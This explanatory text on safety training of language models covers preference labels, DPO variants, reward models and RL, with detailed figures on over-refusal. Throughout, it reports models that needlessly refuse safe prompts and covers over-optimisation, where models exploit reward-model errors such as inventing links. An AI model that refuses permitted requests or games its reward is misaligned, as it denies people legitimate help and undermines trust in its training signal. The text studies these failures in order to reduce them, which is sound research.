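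Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) write in *Constitutional AI* that the earlier assistant was evasive because "evasiveness was rewarded as a response to harmful inputs by our crowdworkers". They add that after one objectionable request, it could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation. For their own tests, they told workers to prefer the less evasive response when two were equally harmless. They say this instruction is why the model trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness did not beat the helpful-only model on harmlessness by a wider margin.

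### Labelling helpfulness and harmlessness separately

Anthropic collected its helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons on different prompts, so nobody judged how helpful the responses to a harmful request were. PKU-SafeRLHF has separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels for the same pair of responses. One of its prompts is a request for the most effective poisons. Response A begins "Sure, you can", and Response B declines. A is more helpful and B is safer. The dataset also has comparisons with a single overall label, which favors B here.

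Separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness let the developer decide how to weigh the two, instead of leaving that to each labeller. They also help when two responses are equally harmless, because the labeller can still mark a careful explanation as more helpful than a curt refusal.

The dataset has 44,600 prompts and 166,800 preference entries, including both separate and combined preferences. People and AI models labeled the data together. They also judged 265,000 individual question-and-answer pairs, marking 46% as unsafe and assigning each unsafe pair a severity level and one or more of 19 harm categories.

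These labels are less informative about over-refusal. Language models wrote most of the prompts from harm categories and severity levels. The described process has no separate step for safe prompts that sound harmful, so a developer would need to add pairs like the shopkeeper's.

### Using safety labels without reinforcement learning

Safe RLHF combines the labels by training a second scoring model for harm, called a cost model, and then using RL. Two later methods use safety labels in a loss like DPO's.

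*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts with helpfulness comparisons and a yes/no safety label for each response. The method reorders or removes pairs so that an unsafe response is never the preferred one. It can also add a safety margin, a constant in the loss that increases the required gap between a safe response and an unsafe one. The paper proves that, under mild assumptions, the ideal solution is the most helpful model that never gives an unsafe response, subject to the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

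Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, or BFPO, instead give each pair a numerical target. If s₁ is 1 when the more helpful response is safe and 0 otherwise, and s₂ does the same for the less helpful response, the target is

g = 1.5 s₁ − 0.5 s₂ − 0.5

A squared loss then moves the gap between the two log ratios towards g/τ, where τ is a constant like DPO's β. A positive target favours the more helpful response, and a negative target favours the less helpful one. The table compares the two methods.

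| More helpful response | Less helpful response | SafeDPO | BFPO target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | Keeps the order, with a margin | 1 |
| Safe | Safe | Keeps the order | 0.5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Drops the pair | −0.5 |
| Unsafe | Safe | Reverses the order, with a margin | −1 |

SafeDPO and BFPO differ most when both responses in a pair are unsafe. SafeDPO gets no training signal from the pair, while BFPO trains the model to prefer the less helpful response because it gives less help with something harmful.

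Kim and colleagues trained models on about 27,000 PKU-SafeRLHF examples. On the dataset's test prompts, an automatic scorer classified about 97% of responses from the model trained with SafeDPO as harmless. The results on XSTest, which checks whether models refuse safe requests, show a drawback.

| Training method | Safe prompts refused, fully or partly | Harmless responses to unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
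| DPO on helpfulness labels | 0% | 14.5% |
| The same, without pairs where an unsafe response won | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| DPO on harmlessness labels | 4% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

Removing the pairs where the preferred response was unsafe helped only a little. SafeDPO also reverses such pairs when the other response is safe, which gives the model many more examples of a safe response being preferred to an unsafe one. Reversing pairs seems to matter more than the margin, since the model was already highly safe without a margin.

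SafeDPO refused about three times as many safe prompts as DPO trained on harmlessness labels. Kim and colleagues attribute this to SafeDPO's strict ban on unsafe responses, which makes the model cautious when a safe prompt resembles an unsafe one. The training data probably also contributed. SafeDPO never reverses a pair in which a safe, helpful answer beats a refusal, but it can learn from such pairs only if the dataset contains them.

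Zhang and colleagues tested BFPO on Mistral 7B with 30,000 helpfulness examples and 30,000 safety examples. They measured helpfulness with AlpacaEval, an automatic test on general instructions, and used a classifier to find harmful responses. IPO is a variant of DPO that uses a squared loss and the same target for every pair.

| Method and data | Helpfulness score | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|
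| DPO, helpfulness data only | 11.0 | 62.9% |
| DPO, safety data only | 4.3 | 96.9% |
| DPO, both | 14.7 | 39.7% |
| IPO, both | 13.2 | 89.8% |
| BFPO, both | 13.3 | 95.2% |

A model trained with DPO on safety data alone lost most of its helpfulness. Training on a simple mix of the safety and helpfulness datasets made the model less safe than training on helpfulness data alone, so including both kinds of judgement in the data doesn't guarantee that a model learns both.

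BFPO did much better than DPO when trained on the same data, but its safety labels explain only part of the gain. IPO reached 89.8% harmless responses without BFPO's varying targets, which suggests that much of the gain came from the squared loss. BFPO also drew equal batches from the two datasets. Removing both those batches and the final −0.5 in the target lowered its harmless responses to 88.8% but raised its helpfulness score to 15.6. None of these measures tests over-refusal, so these results don't show how BFPO affects responses to boundary prompts.

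### Reversing 65 labels

Even a few dozen labels can measurably change over-refusal. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (October 2026), Lyu and Rahmani trained Google's Gemma 4 12B with DPO on the same 465 pairs under two sets of labels.

The language model Llama 3.3 70B recorded features of each prompt and response, such as whether the prompt asked for a specific method and whether the response refused. Eight fixed rules turned these features into a verdict on each response. From best to worst, the verdicts were helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance. In each pair, the response with the better verdict was labelled as preferred.

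For the original labels, Llama described the prompt again each time it read a response. In 291 of the 481 initial pairs, it described the same prompt differently for the two responses. For the new labels, it described each prompt once, without seeing any response, and the rules used that description for both responses. This change reversed 65 of the 465 labels.

The researchers trained Gemma five times on each set, with different random seeds. On 1,319 hard but safe OR-Bench prompts, it refused 45.2% before training, 43.8% after training on the original labels and 40.8% after training on the new ones. The difference between the two trained rates was 2.99 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.82 to 4.15. On 655 toxic prompts, refusal rates were 84.7% with the original labels and 85.0% with the new ones, too close to show a difference.

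Lyu and Rahmani call the comparison exploratory and state several limits:

- **Correctness:** The experiment doesn't show which labels were right. The new procedure also changed both how Llama read the prompts and whether the two responses shared a description, so the result can't separate these effects.
- **Scope:** The team tested one set of rules and one trained model on a selected group of pairs. The intervals cover variation between training runs, but not uncertainty about the labels or the choice of test prompts.
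- **Measurement:** The refusal detector searched for set patterns in the first 400 characters. A response that it did not count as a refusal could still be unhelpful or unsafe.

The recorded features also make some errors easier to find. The researchers compared Llama's descriptions of 200 prompts with the judgements of six people. On whether a prompt asked for explicit steps, Llama differed from the most common human answer on 43 of 182 usable prompts, always by answering yes when the human answer was no. On a sensitive topic, this mistake can make the rules treat a needless refusal as justified, and a preference label alone would not reveal the mistake.

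### Disagreement about what is unsafe

Labellers often disagree about safety even when they work carefully. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had people in the US rate 350 conversations in which someone tried to provoke a chatbot. After removing 19 raters for poor work, they had 104 ratings of every conversation. A rating counted as unsafe if the person answered yes to any question about harm, bias, misinformation, political content or policy violations. About 60% of the ratings were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

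A trust and safety expert also labelled each conversation, and five others checked the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of conversations. On 30% of all conversations, the expert label was "unsafe" and the crowd's was "safe", and on 4% it was the reverse. Training on the expert labels would therefore produce a more cautious model than training on the crowd's.

Most labelling projects use only three to five raters per item, so the result can depend on who is chosen. Suppose 60% of potential raters consider a conversation safe and 40% unsafe. The majority of a random panel of three would call it unsafe 35% of the time, and the majority of a panel of five would do so 32% of the time.

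More raters reduce this kind of chance error, but they can't resolve disagreements of principle. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), specialists judging the safety of mental health responses disagreed because they applied different professional frameworks. Clearer rules also help only partly. Raters in *BabelSafe* (2026) could see the relevant rule but still matched the dataset's label on only 72.6% of responses near the boundary.

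Language models used as labellers also disagree with each other. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that pairs of models gave conflicting safety labels to 10% to 20% of examples in BeaverTails, an earlier dataset related to PKU-SafeRLHF.

DPO can turn a modest majority among labellers into a strong tendency in the model. If 60% of labellers prefer a refusal and 40% prefer an answer, the ideal Bradley-Terry reward difference is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. DPO's ideal solution divides this by β, so with β at 0.1, the model's odds of refusing rise by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that started out equally likely to refuse or answer would end up refusing almost every time, though training may stop before it gets that far.

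## Training a reward model and optimising against it

A reward model applies the labellers' judgements to responses that nobody has labelled, including new kinds of refusal that the language model starts to write during RL, whereas DPO trains on a fixed set of labelled pairs. Training a reward model and running RL against it costs more than DPO, and small errors in the reward model's scores can greatly change how often the language model refuses.

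### Fitting the reward model

A reward model usually starts as a copy of a chat model. The developer replaces its last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single score. In *Llama 2*, a report on Meta's openly released models, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) say they started from the chat model so that the reward model would have the same knowledge. A reward model with less knowledge might give high scores to invented facts.

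For a prompt x with a preferred response w and a rejected response l, the loss is

L = −log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l) − m)

If m is zero, this is the Bradley-Terry loss. Meta's labellers recorded how much better the preferred response was, and the team used a larger margin m for stronger preferences. A gap of 1.2 between two scores gives a loss of 0.26 with no margin and 0.60 with a margin of 1, so training pushes the scores further apart when labellers strongly prefer one response.

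Reward models are much better at easy comparisons than at hard ones. On Meta's safety test set, the safety reward model matched the labellers' choices 94% of the time when they had rated one response significantly better, 66% when they had rated it slightly better, and 55% when the difference was negligible or they were unsure. Random scores would match 50%. Comparisons between a cautious answer to a boundary prompt and a polite refusal may often be hard.

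### The reinforcement learning objective

For prompts x and the language model's own responses y, RL maximises

J = E[r(x, y) − β log(p(y | x) / p₀(y | x))]

E is the average over these prompts and responses, and p, p₀ and β mean the same as in the DPO loss. The term with β penalises drift from the starting model. The average of the log ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the current model and the starting one.

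If a response has become 20 times as probable as it was at the start, then with β at 0.05 the penalty is 0.05 × ln 20, or about 0.15. At the ideal solution, this response would score 0.15 more than one whose probability had not changed.

A smaller β lets the model drift further for the same gain in score. Touvron and colleagues used 0.01 for their two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used 0.05 in their main RL experiments in *RewardBench 2*. These values are only roughly comparable, because reward models score on different scales.

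Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) was long the most common reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. It raises the probability of responses that score better than expected, lowers the probability of those that score worse, and limits how much one update can change the model. A newer algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled eight responses at a time.

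### What scoring new responses adds

RL's main benefit is correcting bad habits that appear during training. Suppose the model stops refusing the shopkeeper's question about shoplifting methods but starts answering with a vague paragraph about the importance of security. No pair in a fixed dataset contains this evasion, so DPO has no direct way to discourage it. In RL, the reward model scores the new response, and a low score makes that response less likely.

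A reward model trained on a fixed set of labels can score many more responses than people labelled. Llama 2's PPO runs lasted 200 to 400 iterations of 512 responses each, so a single run used scores for about 100,000 to 200,000 responses without any new human labels.

A reward model's scores are reliable only for responses similar to those the labellers judged. Touvron and colleagues warn that its accuracy can fall quickly as the language model changes. They collected new comparisons of responses from the latest versions every week and kept retraining the reward models.

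RL also needs more computation. DPO uses the model in training and a frozen copy. PPO adds at least one reward model and usually a value model, which predicts the score a response will get. Each PPO iteration on the largest Llama 2 model took about 330 seconds, so a run of 200 to 400 iterations took between 18 and 37 hours.

Downloading a ready-made reward model doesn't always save this effort. Malik and colleagues ran PPO from the same starting language model with each of 17 reward models. Reward models built on a different version of the underlying model often gave poor results, even with high benchmark scores. The team therefore recommends copying a good reward model's training recipe instead of using the model itself.

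Another weakness of RL is that, unlike demonstrations and fixed comparisons, it can reinforce only what the model writes. If a model refuses the shopkeeper's question 98% of the time, a group of eight responses has only a 15% chance of containing an answer. When all eight are similar refusals, their scores do not show that answering would have been better, whereas a labeller could supply the missing answer.

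The same thing happens with harmful prompts. In a preliminary study with yes/no safety scores, Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that all eight responses were unsafe in half of the groups. Every response in such a group had the same score, so the group gave GRPO no training signal about safety.

### How near-equal scores lead to refusals

A reward model that gives a refusal and a helpful answer nearly the same score can make a language model refuse far more often. Suppose the shopkeeper's question has only two possible responses, a useful list and a flat refusal, and the starting model refuses 20% of the time. The two responses' scores differ by 0.02, which corresponds to a 50.5% to 49.5% split among labellers under the Bradley-Terry formula.

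The exact solution from the section on DPO multiplies the odds of refusing by e^(gap/β). The table gives the resulting refusal rates.

| β | Refusal scores 0.02 higher | Answer scores 0.02 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23% | 17% |
| 0.05 | 27% | 14% |
| 0.01 | 65% | 3% |
| 0.005 | 93% | 0.5% |

With a small β, a difference that labellers would hardly notice determines whether the model nearly always refuses or nearly always answers. Real training may stop well before the model reaches these rates.

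GRPO can amplify small gaps in another way. Suppose six of eight sampled responses are answers that score 0.50 and two are refusals that score 0.52. After GRPO subtracts the mean score and divides by the standard deviation, each refusal has an advantage of about +1.7 and each answer about −0.6. These advantages would be almost the same if the refusals scored 1.30, because the division removes the size of the gap. In practice the answers' scores also vary among themselves, which weakens the effect.

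So far the error could go either way. Harmful prompts tip the balance towards refusal. In the two-response case, the push that a prompt gives towards refusing is

p(1 − p)(r_refusal − r_answer)

where p is the current probability of refusing. Suppose the model also refuses a thief's request 20% of the time, and the reward model gives a refusal of that request 0.9 and a list of tricks 0.1. The push towards refusing the thief is 0.16 × 0.8, or 0.128. If the shopkeeper's answer correctly scores 0.02 more than a refusal, the push towards answering is 0.16 × 0.02, or 0.0032.

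The thief's prompt pushes the model towards refusing 40 times as hard as the shopkeeper's question pushes it towards answering. The experiments on demonstrations showed that learning to refuse harmful prompts partly carries over to similar safe ones. If just 3% of the push from the thief's prompt carries over to the shopkeeper's question, the model will drift towards refusing both, even though the reward model ranks the responses to the shopkeeper correctly.

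The KL penalty does little to prevent a rise in refusals. Moving from a 20% to a 50% refusal rate on the shopkeeper's question produces a KL divergence of 0.22, which lowers the reward by 0.002 points when β is 0.01.

The training pressure from the thief's request weakens as the model learns to refuse nearly every such request, but by then the model may also refuse the shopkeeper. Only the small gap of 0.02 and the weak penalty would discourage that refusal. In one OpenAI experiment, RL against a reward model produced a model that refused every safe test prompt. A developer can reduce this risk by collecting more comparisons on safe boundary prompts, so that useful answers score clearly higher than needless refusals.

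### Over-optimisation

RL searches for responses with high scores, and some responses score highly because of errors in the reward model. Over-optimisation occurs when training keeps raising the score but stops improving the responses or makes them worse. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes reward models as proxies for the true objective and covers over-refusal in its chapter on over-optimisation.

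Selecting the highest-scoring response favours errors that raise the score. Suppose each score is the sum of a response's true quality and a random error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 100 responses will, on average, score 3.5 above the mean, but half of that margin will be error. The selected response is still better than average, but a systematic error is more dangerous because training can repeat it on every prompt. For example, Anthropic's labellers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work, so a reward model fitted to their choices could teach a language model to invent links.

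The penalty limits over-optimisation by keeping responses close to those of the starting model, where the reward model is more likely to be accurate. The developer also needs an independent check. Touvron and colleagues compared their reward model's scores with those of a more general reward model trained on public data, and had people evaluate the major versions. They saw no divergence and suggest that their frequent updates may have helped prevent it.

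### Llama 2's two reward models

Llama 2 is now far behind the best models, but Meta's report on it gives an unusually detailed account of safety training with human labels. The team stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540. When they checked 180 examples, they found that the model's own responses were often as good as those written by people, so they moved more of the labelling effort to comparisons and eventually collected more than 1.4 million of them.

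A few thousand safety demonstrations were enough to start with. Labellers then wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe behaviour, compared two responses to each and chose the safer one. Both responses were safe in 47% of these comparisons, both were unsafe in 35%, and only the preferred response was safe in the other 18%. The team excluded comparisons in which labellers had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one.

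Touvron and colleagues trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because a single model would have to learn two conflicting standards and also distinguish hostile prompts from safe ones. Helpfulness data made up about a tenth of the safety model's training mix and especially improved its accuracy when both responses were safe, the kind of comparison needed to recognise a needless refusal.

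During RL, a fixed rule chose which score to use:

- **Safety score:** The team used this if the prompt had a tag marking it as potentially risky, or if the response's safety score was below 0.15.
- **Helpfulness score:** The team used this in all other cases.

On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that scored below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe responses scored that low. The tags were therefore an important second safeguard.

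The tags could also encourage over-refusal. On a tagged prompt, helpfulness counts only as far as the safety model happens to reward it. If the shopkeeper's question has a tag, a curt refusal can easily score higher than a useful list.

The team also used context distillation. They added an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before hostile prompts, then trained the model to give the resulting answers without the instruction. This sometimes made good responses vague, so they kept a new answer only if the safety reward model scored it higher than the original. They didn't use the technique on ordinary helpful prompts, where it could cause more false refusals.

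To test the effect of safety data, the team trained six versions of the model on 0% to 100% of a set of about 100,000 safety examples. All six were also trained on about 900,000 helpfulness examples. Average safety scores improved greatly as the amount of safety data increased, while average helpfulness scores stayed about the same.

False refusals nevertheless increased. When trained on all the safety data, the model wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary helpfulness prompts. The rate was much higher on 210 borderline prompts that sounded dangerous but were safe, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a type of sweet. The average helpfulness score did not reflect this problem because it was measured on ordinary prompts. Röttger and colleagues' XSTest results for Llama 2 show the same problem.

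The report describes this experiment as part of the RL stage, but the team trained the six versions with the procedure it used for demonstrations. The results therefore show the effect of more safety data. They don't compare training methods, so they are not evidence that RL caused the extra refusals.

### Setting a limit on harm

Llama 2's rule switches between two scores, whereas Safe RLHF (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trains the model to be as helpful as possible while keeping average harm below a limit.

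The method trains a reward model on helpfulness comparisons, and a separate cost model on harmlessness comparisons and labels that mark each response as safe or unsafe. The comparisons teach the cost model which of two responses is more harmful, but they leave its zero point open. The labels set that point so that unsafe responses should have a positive cost and safe ones a negative cost.

With r for reward, c for cost and d for the developer's limit, the aim is to

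maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d

RL applies the limit by maximising r − λc, where λ is the current weight on the harm score c. λ rises when the average harm score is above the limit and falls when it is below. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model still applies.

Suppose an answer to a boundary prompt has a reward of 2 and a cost of 0.5, while a refusal has a reward of 0.5 and a cost of −1. If λ is 0.5, the answer scores 1.75 and the refusal scores 1. If λ is 2, the refusal scores 2.5 and the answer scores 1. The two tie when λ is 1.

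An adjustable penalty weight should help against over-refusal. With a fixed weight, the model can keep raising its score by becoming more cautious, even when it is already safe enough. In Safe RLHF, the weight λ falls once the average cost is below the limit, so helpfulness counts for more again.

However, the limit applies to the average cost, not to each response, so the low costs of many harmless responses can offset the high cost of a dangerous one. A needless refusal can also help the model meet the limit if the cost model assigns it an even lower cost than a useful answer.

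In the XSTest comparison by Kim and colleagues, Safe RLHF did only slightly better than DPO trained on harmlessness labels. The differences amount to two of the 250 safe prompts and six of the 200 unsafe ones. The extra scoring model and the RL stage added little on this test.

### How well reward models judge refusals

Developers can check a reward model before using it for RL. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, a benchmark in which each item is a prompt with one better and one worse response. The reward model gets an item right if it scores the better response higher, so random guessing would average 50% accuracy.

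Two parts of RewardBench use prompts from XSTest. One has 154 unsafe prompts, where the better response is a refusal, and the other has 250 safe prompts, where the better response is an answer. The table compares four of the more than 80 models tested.

| Model used to score responses | Prefers a refusal to unsafe prompts | Prefers an answer to safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 100% | 87.2% |
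| Starling-RM-34B | 97.4% | 93.6% |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 80.5% | 41.6% |
| UltraRM-13B | 66.2% | 94.8% |

Qwen1.5-14B-Chat did worse than guessing on the safe prompts, so training against its scores would probably encourage over-refusal. UltraRM-13B had the opposite problem. ArmoRM had the highest overall score on the benchmark but still preferred a refusal on 32 of the 250 safe prompts.

By 2025, the best reward models were very good at recognising when a refusal was right. The safety part of RewardBench 2 has 450 prompts with four responses each, so guessing gives 25%. The 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list scored between 88.1% and 96.9%. Overall scores were about 20 points lower on average than on the original RewardBench, but safety was one of the easier parts of RewardBench 2.

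These results are weak evidence about over-refusal. Each safety item in RewardBench 2 has three responses that comply with the request and one that doesn't, and only the one that doesn't is correct. A reward model that always preferred refusals would therefore get a perfect safety score. A developer worried about over-refusal still needs a test like the safe half of the XSTest items.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee good results from RL either. Malik and colleagues found that the benchmark scores of 113 reward models had a correlation of 0.87 with how useful the models were for choosing the best of 16 responses. In PPO, however, reward models with overall scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similar results, provided they suited the language model being trained. The team used general tasks, so the relationship could differ for refusals.

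### Which refusals reward models prefer

A reward model also influences how a language model refuses. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues compared the preferences of users and reward models among five kinds of response:

- **Direct refusal:** a short statement that the model can't answer
- **Explained refusal:** a refusal that gives a reason
- **Redirection:** a refusal that offers related, safer information
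- **Partial compliance:** general information without actionable details or any explicit refusal
- **Full compliance:** a complete answer

In the user study, 480 people in the US judged 3,840 responses to requests. Each request came with a harmless or malicious motive for the participant to imagine. Whatever the motive, participants liked full compliance best. They liked partial compliance next best, and it lowered perceptions such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a direct refusal did.

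The researchers then scored the same five kinds of response with five reward models and GPT-4o as a judge. Partial compliance often scored lowest. When the motive was malicious, a direct refusal scored highest with several of the models. Training against these scores could therefore make a model more curt than users would like.

The scoring models also ranked responses differently from one another. On a set of harmful-sounding requests, QRM-Gemma-2-27B ranked full compliance first even when the motive was malicious, although it scored 95.8% on the safety part of RewardBench 2. A model can evidently score high on a benchmark and still rank responses very differently from other models when a request's risk depends on context.

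Users weren't necessarily right where they disagreed with reward models. They also liked full answers to malicious requests, which a safety policy has to rule out. Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as deliberately vague, so users may not realise the model is withholding something. A developer who wants openness might reasonably prefer an explained refusal or a redirection. Participants were also playing a role in a single exchange, and someone who really needed the answer might find a vague reply more frustrating.

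Like DPO, a reward model can learn a considerate style only from comparisons that favour that style. Some reward models also take a written rule as input, which makes the standard for judging responses explicit.

### Comparing DPO with reinforcement learning

Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B, a model that reasons before it answers, with both DPO and GRPO. They used ArmoRM as the reward model for RL. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses on three sets of dangerous prompts, the percentage of safe XSTest prompts refused, and average accuracy on four reasoning tests.

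| Measure | Before training | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses, HarmBench | 35.1% | 31.9% | 27.7% |
| Harmful responses, StrongREJECT | 4.5% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| Harmful responses, WildJailbreak | 38.4% | 34.9% | 30.1% |
| Safe prompts refused, XSTest | 0.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Reasoning accuracy | 76.1% | 78.9% | 78.1% |

GRPO made the model somewhat safer than DPO. After training with either method, the model refused five of the 250 safe prompts, up from one before training. The comparison is only moderately strong evidence, because both methods were baselines for the team's own method and the paper doesn't explain how the team built DPO's pairs. Janiak and colleagues also got similar results from DPO and reward-model RL on an older model.

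The result for over-refusal depends heavily on the starting model. The same paper applied GRPO to four models.

| Model | Harmful responses on HarmBench, before and after | Safe XSTest prompts refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 38.2% → 32.6% | 0.8% → 0.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 35.1% → 27.7% | 0.4% → 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 57.0% → 31.9% | 1.2% → 6.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 52.3% → 18.8% | 0.4% → 25.6% |

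The models that became much safer on HarmBench also refused more safe prompts. The DeepSeek 8B model's average reasoning accuracy also fell, from 67.7% to 63.3%.

Training on fixed pairs can also cause over-refusal. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that DPO on safety data lowered a model's accuracy on an over-refusal test from 91.8% to 80.7%. When the pairs were selected in a more standard way, safety reached 100% but accuracy on the same test fell as low as 51.8%. The choice of data can therefore matter more than the choice between DPO and RL.

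Chen, Zhang and colleagues reduced over-refusal by rewarding responses to harmful and safe prompts differently during RL. For harmful prompts, the reward was the safety score alone. For safe prompts, it was the lower of the safety score and the average of the safety, usefulness and honesty scores. Suppose a needless refusal scores 0.9 for safety, 0.1 for usefulness and 0.8 for honesty, while a good answer scores 0.85, 0.9 and 0.85. The refusal would get the higher reward if only safety counted, but under the combined reward it gets 0.6 and the answer gets 0.85.

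The team also applied an extra KL penalty to safe prompts only, so the model could change its responses to harmful requests while staying close to its original behaviour on safe ones. Qwen3 8B refused 14.4% of safe XSTest prompts when trained with neither the extra penalty nor the combined reward. The penalty alone reduced this to 7.8%, the combined reward alone to 6.6%, and both together to 1.2%. The exact sizes of these reductions are uncertain because the paper's average safety errors for some versions are too low to be consistent with their refusal rates.

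The full method also trained the model on demonstrations of safe responses to harmful prompts, so that it could still learn when all eight of its own responses were unsafe. With all these changes, harmful responses from Qwen3 8B on HarmBench fell to 4.0%, compared with 27.7% under ordinary GRPO. On the DeepSeek 8B model, the method left more harmful responses than ordinary GRPO, 20.9% compared with 18.8%, but the model refused 0.4% of safe prompts instead of 25.6%.

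## Aiming human effort: narrower questions and harder examples

A developer can get more from each human label by asking a narrower question, such as whether a reply broke a specific rule. They can also choose which examples people label, so that people judge the cases automatic labelling gets wrong. Both practices are called targeted human feedback, but they solve different problems. A narrower question helps when labellers interpret a broad one in different ways, and choosing examples helps when a language model could label most of the data correctly.

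### One rule at a time

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that answers factual questions and can search the web for evidence. The team started from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, and broke good behaviour down into 23 rules. One is "Do not make statements which are threatening." Another forbids financial advice but allows answers to general questions about investment. Each rule had to be short and make sense alone, because labellers saw a different one for each conversation. The team did not try to cover every possible harm.

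Labellers did two tasks. In one, they chose the best of several replies, as in ordinary preference labelling. In the other, called adversarial probing, each labeller saw one rule, tried to get the model to break it, and then recorded whether it did.

To test whether naming a rule helps, the researchers collected 1,078 conversations with the original chatbot. Labellers targeted a specific rule in about half of them and tried to provoke any harmful statement in the rest, where their instructions listed the rules as examples. Labellers who targeted a rule were more likely to get the model to break it. The difference was especially clear for financial advice, which people rarely thought of when they could choose any harm. A developer could use the same approach to collect conversations about a part of the written policy that has little data.

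The broad instruction was still useful. At least 19 of the conversations collected with it revealed harms that no specific rule covered, all of them involving dangerous information or misinformation. A developer who asks only about existing rules would miss such gaps.

### What narrower questions improve

Two labellers then judged each conversation against every specific rule and against a general rule, "Do not make statements that could be considered harmful". Glaese and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

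α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 if labellers always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance predicts. It was 0.37 for the general rule and 0.53 when the team combined the answers about specific rules into a single verdict on whether the model had broken any of them. Labellers disagreed 63% as often as chance predicts on the general question and 47% as often on the specific ones. The 95% intervals for alpha, 0.29 to 0.46 and 0.47 to 0.59, do not overlap. Asking about specific rules removed some of the disagreement, but people can still differ on whether a sentence is, say, a stereotype.

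The team also tested whether a reward model learns more from labels tied to specific rules. They used the 538 conversations in which labellers had targeted a specific rule, with 70% for training and 30% for testing. Two models learned to predict whether a conversation broke any rule:

- **General classifier:** This model learned from one label per conversation, which was "unsafe" if the chatbot had broken any rule.
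- **Rule-conditioned reward model:** This model read the conversation together with the text of one rule and predicted "Yes" or "No" for that rule. Its overall score for a conversation was the highest probability of a violation that it gave for any rule.

The measure was AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms as the threshold for calling a conversation unsafe changes. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Suppose three unsafe conversations score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two safe ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The unsafe conversation scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores would give an AUC of about 0.5, and perfect scores would give 1.

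| Training data | General classifier | Rule-conditioned reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| All | 0.77 | 0.85 |

The rule-conditioned model did better with about 190 training conversations than the general classifier did with about 380. Needing fewer conversations matters when reading them can distress people, but it doesn't reduce the number of judgements in the same proportion, because labellers had to judge each conversation against every rule. The general classifier's labels came from those same judgements.

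The two models also differed in how they produced their output, not only in their labels. The rule-conditioned model gave its verdict as a word, which suits a language model, while the general classifier used a new output layer. This difference may explain some of the gap. A high AUC is also weak evidence about over-refusal here, because every test conversation came from someone trying to make the chatbot misbehave.

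### Combining rules and preferences

During RL, Sparrow's reward for each reply was the sum of a preference score and a rule score. The rule score was the predicted probability that the model had followed each rule, averaged over all the rules. Because the two scores had different ranges, the team rescaled each by its running mean and standard deviation before adding them. Smaller additional rewards encouraged valid, concise replies, and the team applied the usual KL penalty. The training prompts included factual questions, people's attacks on earlier versions and attacks written by a language model.

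An average over many rules can hide a serious violation. If a reply certainly breaks one of 23 rules and follows the rest, its average falls only from 1 to 0.96. Rescaling by the standard deviation can widen this gap, because the standard deviation is small when most replies follow every rule.

The finished system also generated eight replies to each message and showed the user the one with the highest value of

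R = σ(r − r̄) × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)^(1/n)

Here r is the reply's preference score, r̄ is the average preference score, and qᵢ is the predicted probability that the reply follows rule i. Suppose a reply with an average preference score has only a 10% chance of following one of 23 rules and is certain to follow the others. The second factor is then 0.1^(1/23), or 0.90. A preference score 0.21 higher would make up for this. A reply that probably breaks a rule could therefore match or beat an average reply that follows them all, even if labellers preferred it by only about 55% to 45%.

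Using the lowest rule score instead of the average would prevent this, but could cause over-refusal. If 23 rules each wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies, independently of one another, 21% of harmless replies would be flagged by at least one rule.

Combining the preference and rule scores worked better than using preferences alone. RL on preferences alone made replies more popular but increased rule violations. Adding adversarial conversations to the training prompts reduced violations, and so did adding the rule score. The version trained with both additions had the fewest violations, and labellers still clearly preferred it to the original chatbot. In the final evaluation, labellers trying to make Sparrow break one of 18 rules succeeded in 8% of conversations.

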